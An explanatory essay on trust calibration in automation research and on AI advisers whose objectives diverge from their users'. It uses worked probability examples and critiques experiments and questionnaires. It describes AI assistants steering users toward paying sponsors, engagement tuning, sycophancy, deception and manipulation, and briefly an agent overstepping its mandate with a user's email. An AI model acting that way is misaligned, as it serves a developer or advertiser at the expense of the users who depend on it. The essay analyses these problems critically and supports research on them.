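# User trust in machines whose objectives differ from the user's

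## How automation research defines and measures trust

Researchers who study trust in automation examine when people hand a task to a machine and whether they are right to. The field is part of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and it developed from studies of workers who supervise an automatic system and can switch it off. For example, an airline pilot chooses between using the autopilot and flying by hand, and an operator in a paper mill or pasteurization plant chooses between using the automatic controller and setting the pumps manually. The machine often does the job better than the person but occasionally does it much worse, and the person rarely has time to work out which is the case.

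Researchers took up the problem in the 1980s, when computerised decision aids were spreading and the public was worried about the safety of nuclear plants. Muir proposed a model of trust between people and machines in 1987, and in 1994 Lee and Moray linked operators' trust and self-confidence to their use of automatic controls (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, 2023). In 2004, Lee and Katrina See reviewed the scattered findings, and research on AI advice still uses the review's terms.

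### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent to help them reach their goals, in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is also the most common definition in work on AI.

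Lee and See call trust an attitude because they adopt a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Factors that act later in the chain, such as workload, a shortage of time or the effort of setting up the machine, can change what people do without changing how much they trust it.

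A driver using a navigation app in an unfamiliar city illustrates the difference between trustworthiness, trust and reliance. The app's trustworthiness consists of how current its maps are, how well it handles traffic and what its maker has set it to optimise, and the driver may know none of this. Trust is her expectation that the app will get her there on time. Reliance is following its directions, such as turning left when it announces a left turn. She may follow the app despite thinking poorly of it because she is lost, or think highly of it but leave it off because typing in the address would take longer than the trip.

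Users' confidence in their own ability considerably affects how much they trust and use automation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city, who felt sure of themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Lee and Moray similarly found that operators of a simulated pasteurization plant tended to choose manual control when they had high confidence in themselves and little trust in the automatic controller.

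### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a user's trust and the machine's capability, which they also label its trustworthiness. They draw a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. If both run from 0 to 1, and T(c) is the trust a user places in a machine of trustworthiness c, then trust is calibrated on the diagonal line T(c) = c. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

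Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in trustworthiness. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right 95% of the time on common conditions and 55% of the time on rare ones, and a doctor sees equal numbers of each. The aid is right 75% of the time overall. If the doctor expects 75% accuracy on every case, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution. She will trust the aid too little on common conditions and too much on rare ones.

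Specificity concerns what a user's trust applies to. Functional specificity is high when she trusts or distrusts a particular mode or component, and low when her trust reflects the system as a whole. The operators Lee and Moray studied had fairly specific trust, since a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust changes with the machine's reliability from moment to moment, rather than only with its long-run record. Lee and Moray found that trust has inertia, falling gradually after a fault and taking time to recover, roughly along an exponential curve. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), 48 physicians worked through four blocks of cases with an AI system whose reliability declined along the way.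 Their average trust rating fell from 3.40 to 3.03, but only six of them later reported noticing the decline in reliability.

### Misuse and disuse

Bad calibration matters because of what people then do. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the two main failures their names. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect or underuse of it. (They also wrote of "abuse", by which they meant designers and managers automating a job without due regard for the effect on the people who do it.)

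The standard example of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes out, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, and it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the American transport accident investigators to the cruise line, begins its list of causes with the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge, followed by poor training and poor design. The second officer also failed to act on several clues, including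 a buoy that never appeared and lookouts' reports of lights that should not have been there.

Disuse tends to draw less attention. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause is false alarms, which often occur because designers forget how rare the hazard is. For example, an alarm might catch 99% of real hazards and go off wrongly in only 1% of safe checks. If the hazard is present in one check out of 1,000, the alarm will sound about eleven times in those 1,000 checks, and ten of those alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore the alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will eventually ignore a real warning too.

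### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that would justify a user's trust into three categories. Performance is what the machine does, including its reliability, predictability and record at the task. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, whether people are using it as those designers intended, and whether it is well disposed towards the user.

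Research on trust between people at work uses a similar scheme. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. This makes trust an intention, one step after the attitude that Lee and See call trust. The paper divides trustworthiness into three components: ability, which is skill within some domain; integrity, which is holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable; and benevolence, which is wanting to do good to that person, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".

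Their example is a junior employee judging a possible mentor. Even if the mentor knows the profession thoroughly and has always been honest, the employee might hesitate to confess a mistake, because a manager with no particular attachment to the employee may use the confession in whatever way helps the company most. Goodwill alone isn't enough either, since a kind but incompetent mentor can wreck a career. Nor is predictability enough, since people keep bad news from a boss who always punishes whoever brings it.

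Lee and See match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. Performance and ability are nearly the same thing. Process corresponds to integrity because a person of integrity acts consistently on principles you accept, and in a machine the algorithm takes the place of those principles. Purpose is the basis of trust most at issue in the criticism that the field takes a shared goal for granted. It is also the hardest to match, because the automation Lee and See discuss has no intentions and so, strictly, cannot be benevolent. They answer that it "embodies the intentionality of the designers", and that people who know what the designers intended will tend to trust the machine to do that.

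Users rarely have direct information about all three of a machine's performance, process and purpose, so they infer one from another. They take a long run of good performance as a sign of a sound process, and a sound process as a sign of decent intentions. Users who have not seen a machine perform may instead start from a statement of its purpose and infer the rest. Lee and See draw on studies of personal relationships to argue that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone.

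### How a typical experiment works

Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of its items are worded to indicate trust ("the system is dependable") and five to indicate distrust.

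Researchers measure reliance by observing what people do, and the field has largely settled on one design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this design. A participant, usually a layperson, studies a case, gives an answer, and then sees the AI's advice. The participant then keeps or changes the answer, and the researchers score both answers and the advice against a known correct answer. About a third of the studies simulated the AI, which let the experimenters decide when its advice would be wrong.

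Most of the measurement depends on asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the first answer and the advice agree, researchers cannot tell whether the advice had any influence. The informative cases are those where one is right and the other wrong.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
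| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use these counts to calculate two ratios, which measure resolution in behaviour rather than attitude. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the participant switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the participant kept the first answer. A participant who switches in seven of ten cases of the first kind and keeps her answer in six of eight cases of the second scores 0.70 and 0.75. Someone who always follows the machine's advice scores 1 and 0, someone who always ignores it scores 0 and 1, and only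 a person who can tell good advice from bad scores near 1 on both.

Questionnaires and behavioural measures of trust can produce different results, so careful studies collect both. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations than in the correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

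People can follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated roughly 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

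### Why designers try to raise trust

Some people want users to trust machines more because ignoring good advice can do as much harm as trusting a machine too much.

In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system, which coordinates between aircraft so that one climbs and the other descends. The cargo crew were instructed to descend, and did. The airliner's crew were instructed to climb, but an air traffic controller had just told them to descend. The copilot objected that the system's instruction was to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the climb instruction, killing all 71 people aboard. Following the system would probably have saved everyone, but the crew's choice was not simply a matter of too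 little trust. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review of the accident by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, notes that the airliner's operations manual ranked the controller above the system.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The combination outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But where the AI was stronger than the human, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Some of that shortfall presumably comes from people rejecting good advice. A 2024 trial of 50 physicians found a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points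 higher than the unaided group.

Low trust can also persist because people don't use a machine they distrust, so they never see it work well. Lee and See note that this can turn a small initial difference in trust between two operators into a large one, because the operator who relies on the automation trusts it more with experience while the other stays on manual control.

Lee and See begin their list of recommendations with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." To help users understand the machine, they also advise designers to show its past performance and how that varies with the situation, reveal intermediate results, explain its purpose in terms of the user's goals, and take care with human touches such as a conversational voice. They even suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better if users can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

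## What it means for a machine's objective to differ from the user's

A user can understand a machine well and still get bad advice from it if it serves somebody else's interests. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, imagine someone who thinks of her AI assistant as a trusted friend and lets it book her holidays. Its developer has designed it to favour flights and hotels from companies that paid for access to her. Even if the assistant has accurate information about every hotel in Lisbon, gets the dates right and tells her nothing false, it will sometimes book a hotel that suits her less well than another.

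Objective divergence means that the option that best serves the machine's or its owner's objective is not always the one that best serves the user. Let U(x) measure how well option x serves the user, and V(x) how well it serves the objective the machine pursues. The two objectives conflict in a decision if the option with the highest V is not the one with the highest U. If d is the share of decisions in which they conflict, the objectives diverge whenever d is above zero. The machine's objective is whatever its designers or its training have tuned its behaviour to bring about, which does not require the machine to want anything.

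People with different motives can still want the same thing done. A taxi driver on a flat fare wants money and his passenger wants to catch a train, and the quickest route suits them both. If he switches to a meter, he can earn more by taking a detour.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes Askell and colleagues' broader definition of alignment as the "degree of overlap between the way two agents rank different outcomes". For a single recommendation, only the top of each ranking matters. If the assistant and the traveller agreed on the best hotel but disagreed about all the others, she would not notice the disagreement until the best one sold out.

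### Error, deception and manipulation

A user may not be able to tell whether a machine has made an error or has a different objective from hers. Suppose a navigation app adds ten minutes to a driver's trip. It may have made an error, sending her down a closed road because its maps are out of date, or it may have worked as its maker intended, taking her on a longer route because a burger chain paid to have drivers sent past its restaurants.

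One way to separate the two cases is by who benefits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists eight kinds of misalignment among an assistant, its user, its developer and society. In six of them, one party gains disproportionately at another's expense. In the other two, the assistant harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, for example when the technology breaks.

As the machine gets better at whatever its makers tuned it for, it will stop sending the driver down the closed road because its maps will improve. It will also make the burger detour more often, because it will better predict when the driver is hungry.

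Deception means causing someone to believe something false, and manipulation means steering a choice by exploiting a weakness instead of offering reasons. Both are obvious ways for a machine to pursue an objective that differs from the user's, but neither is necessary. The holiday assistant can describe a sponsor's hotel accurately and simply list it first. A machine can also deceive a user whose objective it shares. A calendar app might tell a habitually late user that her train leaves ten minutes earlier than it does, only so that she catches it.

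Divergence from the user's objective is not always wrong. A navigation service that spreads traffic across a city will give some drivers a slower route than they could have had. An assistant that refuses to help its user defraud a neighbour also departs from what the user wants. Under the same list of eight, an assistant that favours its user at society's expense is misaligned.

### Whose objective it is

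The developer is the most common source of divergence, because it decides what the machine does, and continues to do so after the user comes to depend on it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that researchers should therefore study the developer as well as the user and the AI. The developer controls the assistant's behaviour, persona and memory, and how hard it tries to keep users engaged. Users cannot inspect the training data or the evaluations, so they have no independent way to check that the system is working for them. Unlike a doctor, who also exercises judgment on another person's behalf, the developer can change the terms of the relationship at will.

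Lange concludes that developers of assistants that people use over long periods owe those users a duty of loyalty, as a trustee owes one to a beneficiary. On this view, a developer that tunes an assistant for engagement or retention can breach the duty even if no user is harmed. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether digital companies should count as fiduciaries, but one can accept Lange's description of the conflict between developer and user without accepting the legal remedy.

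The conflict may have a less direct source. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that providers have no intrinsic interest in giving the user a good relationship with the machine, but do have an interest in her continuing to use it. Advertisers also have objectives, and they reach the user by buying influence from the provider. An employer can be in a similar position when an employee asks the company's HR assistant whether to accept a redundancy offer, since the employer chose and configured the assistant and is also the other party to the negotiation.

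Faulty training can also produce an objective that differs from the user's without anyone intending it. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose developer fine-tuned it on a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses. Its advice may sound compelling but be unsafe. The developer gains nothing from bad medical advice and has simply made a mistake, but the model's objective still differs from the user's because it has learned to produce what such forums contain, and getting better at that would not make it a better doctor. Similarly, models that learn from people's ratings can learn to give answers that please people, which is called sycophancy.

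### Degrees of divergence, hidden and known

In the mildest cases, the machine's objective includes the same things as the user's but weights them differently, or gives a little weight to something extra. Suppose hotel A is worth 80 points to a traveller and hotel B is worth 77, but only B pays a commission, worth 10 points. An assistant that adds k times the commission to her score for each hotel will recommend B when 77 + 10k is greater than 80, that is, when k is above 0.3. If k is 0.2, the commission can lead the assistant to recommend a worse hotel only when the difference to her is less than 2 points. If k is 3, the difference could be almost 30 points.

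At the extreme, the machine's objective is directly opposed to the user's. If someone haggles over a used car with the dealer's chatbot, every pound the buyer saves is a pound the dealer loses. Most commercial assistants presumably fall between this extreme and full agreement, because a provider whose advice is usually terrible will lose its customers.

Whether the user knows that the machine's objective differs from hers matters as much as the size of the difference. A car buyer who expects the dealer's chatbot to favour the dealer discounts what it tells her, while a traveller who believes the machine is her friend does not.

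Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose interests may differ. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this framework to AI and sorts misalignment by its source. The machine's formal objective may fail to capture what people intended, some parties may know more than others, or the people the machine is supposed to serve may disagree. The holiday assistant mainly involves the last two, since only the developer knows how the assistant ranks hotels, and the developer and the traveller want different things.

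In economic theory, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble. In an idealised model, a principal who could see everything could write a contract that made it worthwhile for the agent to serve her. LaCroix lists three kinds of missing information that prevent this, and all three apply to the traveller. She cannot see which hotels the assistant passed over (hidden action). She could not tell, before she signed up, what its developer had tuned it for (hidden information). If she comes to suspect the assistant, she may have no evidence that would convince a court or regulator (non-verifiability).

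### Encapsulated interest and goodwill

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether trusting someone requires a belief about their motives. Russell Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that I trust you when I think you have reasons of your own to take my interests seriously. You have such reasons because "You value the continuation of our relationship", as quoted in the entry on trust by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. This makes my interests part of yours, and Hardin calls it trust as encapsulated interest. Besides predicting your behaviour correctly, I must believe that you "deliberately take my interests into account because they are mine", as *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes him.

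Hardin's account shows why a user might reasonably trust a company that needs her subscription, and where that trust should stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He values the relationship and considers their interests as far as he must to keep it going. He therefore seems trustworthy by Hardin's standard, which is hard to accept.

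The provider of an app tuned for engagement wants the user to keep using it, so the provider has a reason to serve the interests that bring her back. Those may not include her interest in sleeping, or in getting a quick answer and closing the app.

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting someone, which means depending on their goodwill towards you, from relying on them, which means counting on their behaviour for any other reason, such as habit or fear. (Automation researchers use "reliance" for the user's behaviour itself.) Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his regular walks. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he did not walk for their benefit.

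Baier also considers a shopkeeper whose stock someone might poison. Customers can rely on him to take precautions because he cares about profit. They can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as he can keep them safe without giving up profit. That qualification closely describes objective divergence. While safe food and high profits go together, a customer cannot tell from the food which motive he is acting on, and she can find out only when the two conflict.

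Goodwill is also a flawed test of trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. A confidence trickster, meanwhile, relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Baier herself describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. She means well but betrays the parents' trust, because they left her in charge of the child, not the décor. An AI agent with access to someone's email could easily overstep in the same way.

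Either account, applied strictly, makes it odd to speak of trusting a machine. *Limits of trust in medical AI* argues that AI systems have no goodwill towards patients and no motivation to act in their interests, so the trust people place in a clinician does not transfer to AI. However, the people who build and sell the machine do have motives, which users can trust or distrust. Users also judge machines as though they had motives. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

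Lee and See's definition of trust avoids the dispute because it doesn't specify why the agent helps. But the agent's reasons matter to the user because they determine when the help will stop. A provider that behaves well because it fears bad publicity may behave differently when nobody is likely to find out.

### Trust in competence and trust in alignment

Manzini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trust in an assistant or its developer. Trust in competence is the belief that the assistant or developer has the skill to do what it is supposed to do. Trust in alignment is the belief that it is suitably aligned with the user's values and interests. In the older scheme by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, competence corresponds to ability, while alignment combines integrity and benevolence.

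A user's trust is well placed only if the assistant is capable and aligned, and its developer has the skill and motives to make it so. These conditions can fail separately. The medical assistant trained on Reddit has a developer with decent motives but poor judgment about data. The holiday assistant has a skilled developer and no technical fault.

Everett and colleagues make a similar distinction between performance trust and moral trust. Moral trust includes judgments of whether the system is sincere, but the machine need not have morals for users to make them. They describe a study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the better indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. They also note that a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" on one scale.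 Two users with the same total score may therefore believe quite different things about a machine.

People can trust a product without trusting the company that makes it. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, explain why someone might use a company's products while distrusting the company. The product may have worked well before, she may trust the regulations that the company has to follow, or her job may require it. Her caution will protect her only if she can tell which advice the company's interests affect.

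### An adviser that is 90% accurate

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how much harm a competent adviser can do without being hostile. A user faces many decisions, each with two options, one of which is right for her. The adviser picks the option that is best for its own objective with probability c = 0.9. Its objective conflicts with the user's in a share d = 0.3 of decisions. Without advice, the user chooses correctly with probability h = 0.7.

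The advice can be right for the user in two ways. The objectives may agree and the adviser succeed, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Or the objectives may conflict and the adviser blunder, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. In general:

P(advice is right for the user) = c(1 − d) + (1 − c)d

The formula gives 0.66 here, so a user who is right 70% of the time would do better ignoring an adviser that is 90% accurate by its own standard. Setting the formula equal to h gives the break-even point, d = (c − h)/(2c − 1) = 0.25. If more than a quarter of decisions involve a conflict, following the advice makes her worse off.

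The user and the adviser have very different stakes in how often she follows its advice. She picks the option that suits the adviser with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 when she decides alone, and 0.9 when she follows the advice.

| What the user does | Chance the choice is right for her | Chance it is best for the adviser's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always decides alone | 0.700 | 0.580 |
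| Follows the advice in 20% of decisions | 0.692 | 0.644 |
| Follows the advice in 90% of decisions | 0.664 | 0.868 |
| Always follows the advice | 0.660 | 0.900 |
| Decides the conflicting cases alone and follows the rest | 0.840 | 0.720 |

If a more appealing design raises her reliance from 20% to 90% of decisions, she loses 2.8 percentage points and the adviser gains 22.4. She is unlikely to notice the loss. She would need to know the outcomes of about 2,100 decisions where she followed the advice and 2,100 where she didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 66% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

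Her experience might even mislead her. If she first asks the adviser about things in which no sponsor has an interest, such as opening hours, she will find it right 90% of the time. If she then expects the same accuracy from its hotel recommendations, she will overtrust it by 24 percentage points.

Making the adviser more competent helps her little. Each extra point of competence raises the accuracy of the advice by 1 − 2d points, which is only 0.4 when d is 0.3. Even a perfectly competent adviser would be right for her 70% of the time, as often as she is right on her own. When d is above 0.5, more competence hurts her. At d = 0.6, for example, an adviser with c = 0.6 is right for her 48% of the time, and one with c = 0.9 is right only 42% of the time.

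Resolution helps far more. If she knew the adviser's average accuracy perfectly, her best option would be to ignore the adviser and score 0.70. If she could spot the conflicting cases and decide those herself, she would score 0.84. If she spotted only half of them, with no false alarms, she would still score 0.75.

With only two options, she could do even better by taking the opposite of the advice whenever there is a conflict, which would make her right 90% of the time. For the same reason, an adviser whose objective is always opposed to hers would be very useful if she knew it was. An adviser is least informative when its objective conflicts with hers in exactly half of decisions and she can't tell which half, because its advice is then right 50% of the time, however competent it is.

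### Assumptions and unequal stakes

The calculation assumes that the adviser's skill, and the user's skill without advice, are the same whether or not there is a conflict. It also assumes that the user either adopts the advice or ignores it, and is equally likely to follow it in both cases. In practice, people may rely on a machine most where they know least, which may also be where a provider can most easily steer them.

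The adviser in the example also does not react to her. If it could tell that she was reversing its advice, it might change what it recommended. Having only two options also makes its advice right slightly more often. With ten options, an adviser that made a mistake when its objective conflicted with hers would rarely pick her best option by luck. If its errors were spread evenly over the other nine options, its advice would be right about 63% of the time instead of 66%.

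The most important assumption is that every decision matters equally. Suppose instead that a wrong choice costs the user s times as much in conflicting cases as in the others. What counts then is the share of the total stakes that lies in conflicting cases:

D = ds/(1 − d + ds)

If D replaces d in the earlier formulas, they give results weighted by stakes, with the same break-even point of 0.25.

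This can make a mildly biased adviser worth following. If the assistant gives commissions only a small weight, it will override the traveller's interests mostly when two hotels are almost equally good for her. With d still at 0.3 and half as much at stake in conflicts as in other cases, D is about 0.18. The advice then scores 0.76 and her own choice scores 0.70, so she should take the advice even though it picks her best option less often than she would.

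High stakes in the conflicting cases have the opposite effect. Suppose a financial assistant's objective conflicts with the user's in only one decision in ten, but those decisions include her mortgage and pension, and mistakes in them cost three times as much as mistakes in the others. The assistant's advice is right 82% of the time and her own judgment 70%, but D is exactly 0.25, so following the advice gains her nothing. If mistakes in the conflicting decisions cost four times as much, she would do better alone.

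## Whether calibration research assumes a shared goal

Calibration can protect a user from a self-interested adviser only if she considers the adviser's interests when judging how trustworthy it is. A critic of the field could argue that calibration research usually leaves those interests out. On this view, researchers have mostly studied machines that serve their users, and the researchers' recommendations may not apply to machines that partly serve someone else.

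The charge that calibration research assumes a shared goal has four parts. Theorists judge trust by whether it matches a machine's capability, and assume that the designer means well. Experimenters set tasks in which one right answer suits everyone. Questionnaires don't separate suspicion of a machine's motives from doubts about its skill. Many researchers treat higher trust as a success in itself. The evidence is much better for some of these criticisms than for others.

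### Capability and the designer's intent

Lee and See's calibration graph plots trust against capability and leaves out motives. Later in their review, they define trustworthy automation as automation that "performs efficiently and reliably". A holiday assistant could perform efficiently and reliably while steering travellers towards sponsors' hotels.

A defender can reply that capability already depends on whose goals are at stake. Lee and See describe performance as the ability to achieve the operator's goals, and they describe process in much the same way. The adviser from the earlier calculation picks the best option for itself 90% of the time and the best option for the user 66% of the time. On this reading, its capability for the user is 0.66, and she is well calibrated if she trusts it that much. But nobody has to choose between two such numbers in the plants and cockpits that the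 review discusses. For example, the owner and the operator of a pasteurization plant both want the pasteurizing done properly.

Lee and See's account of purpose relies more on the designer meaning well. One of their tests of purpose is whether people use the automation as its designers intended, and a traveller who books the sponsored hotel does. A provider with mixed motives could follow their advice to explain a machine's purpose in terms of the user's goals, but describe only the goals it shares with her. Such a description can influence trust. In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See cite, operators who read a description of the automation's purpose trusted its purpose highly from the start.

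The theory does leave some room for divergent interests. Lee and See define benevolence as the extent to which the other party's motives are aligned with one's own. Their category of purpose includes loyalty, fiduciary responsibility and whether the other party has a "motive to lie", an idea taken from Hovland, Janis and Kelly (1953). They call loyalty, benevolence and shared values the most fundamental elements of trust between people. They also mention a study by Bisantz and Seong in which sabotage affected operators' trust differently from hardware or software faults. However, a saboteur is an outsider attacking a system whose owner and operator share a goal.

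The founding theory includes the concept, but the graph and the definition of trustworthy automation leave it out. Lee later co-wrote *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2021), which argues that trust needs to be reframed as automation becomes more capable and workplace hierarchies become flatter.

### One right answer for both parties

Calibration experiments assume a shared goal more than calibration theory does. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) screened more than 1,000 papers and identified 96 that tried to match people's trust to what a machine could do. Participants looked for dangerous objects in luggage, monitored self-driving cars, searched for potholes and classified plants. In nearly all such tasks, a machine that does its job well also serves the participant.

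Most of these studies varied the machine's capability, usually by changing how often it was right. Chen and colleagues gave participants a system that was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. De Visser and colleagues had people work with a machine whose reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then zero. Helldin and colleagues used a driving simulator in which snow, steep climbs and tight turns made an autonomous car less reliable. Drivers can see snow and learn to be careful in it, but users can't see the commission behind a machine's advice, and advice that is bad because someone profits from it may be bad even in cases that look easy.

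These studies usually test calibration by checking whether people rate the more reliable machine as more trustworthy. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this is only a relative measure. If people expect 95% accuracy from a machine that is right 90% of the time, and 85% from one that is right 60% of the time, they have ranked the machines correctly but overtrusted both.

There are exceptions to the pattern. Two of the 96 papers used a trust game, which in its standard economic form has one player hand over money that the other is free to keep. Some theorists have also modelled robots whose reward weights differ from the user's. But the survey describes trust itself as involving "a cooperative relationship between at least two entities", and most of the experiments took that for granted. (Cooperation doesn't strictly require a shared goal. A customer and a car dealer cooperate in making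 a sale.)

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured calibration carefully without considering interests. The researchers asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, after giving different groups different information about the system. One group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, and the researchers compared these ratings with the system's accuracy and similar statistics.

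The warning about limitations was the only information that reliably affected calibration, and it did so only in the case-by-case ratings. Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They also struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. That confusion did little harm here, since accuracy was all they could want from the system. It would matter more if the system belonged to a clinic that charged for removing moles, because the clinic's interests could differ from the user's.

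Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, build the shared goal into the mathematics. They report that empirical research on trust in AI usually aims to improve the performance of a human-machine team, and they define miscalibration as the reward that such a team loses by following the wrong opinions:

T = |Σ R(o*, x) − Σ r(o, x)|

Here r is the reward the team received for following opinion o in situation x, and R is the reward it would have received for following the best opinion, o*. Both sums run over a series of decisions, and T is zero when calibration is perfect.

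The formula requires the team to have a single reward. In the earlier example, hotel A is worth 80 points to the traveller, while hotel B is worth 77 to her plus a commission of 10 to the provider. She follows the assistant's advice and books B. If the team's reward is her benefit alone, T is 3. If the reward is her benefit plus the commission, B is better by 87 to 80, so T is zero and her trust counts as perfectly calibrated, even though she booked the hotel that is worse for her.

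Experimenters choose tasks with one right answer because they need a way to score the results. Many real tasks also have a right answer that everyone involved wants the machine to find, such as whether a piece of luggage contains a gun. These experiments are good evidence about how people respond to an incompetent machine, but they can't show that the same people would notice a competent machine that serves someone else's interests.

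### What the questionnaires ask

Some trust questionnaires include items about motives. The first item in the most popular one, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, is that the system is deceptive. The next two are that it behaves in an underhanded manner and that the respondent is suspicious of its intent, actions or outputs. The charge that calibration research assumes a shared goal is therefore wrong about the content of this scale.

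Many researchers reverse the five distrust items and average all 12 into one score, which can hide a user's belief that the system is deceptive. Suppose a user gives the system 6 out of 7 on every trust item, 7 on the distrust items about deception, underhandedness and suspicion, and 2 on the other two. Her score is 4.75, above the midpoint of 4. Someone who thinks the system is honest but mediocre could get the same score.

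Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately. In their study of 1,485 people, the two scores correlated at −0.70, compared with about −0.95 in the original work on the scale, and a two-factor model fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. They acknowledge that mixing positively and negatively worded items can by itself produce two factors. They also cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

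Even a separate distrust score wouldn't show whether users suspected a machine's motives. The "untrustworthy" systems in the study were only incompetent. Participants watched a video of a chatbot that got basic facts wrong, such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000, or of an automated car that didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian. The average distrust score was 4.81 for the bad chatbot and 2.31 for a good one, and the gap was similar for the cars. If basic errors are enough to raise a score that includes deception, researchers can't tell from a high score whether users think a machine is dishonest or incompetent. To find out, they would have to report the items on deception and intent separately, and test a machine that is skilled but biased.

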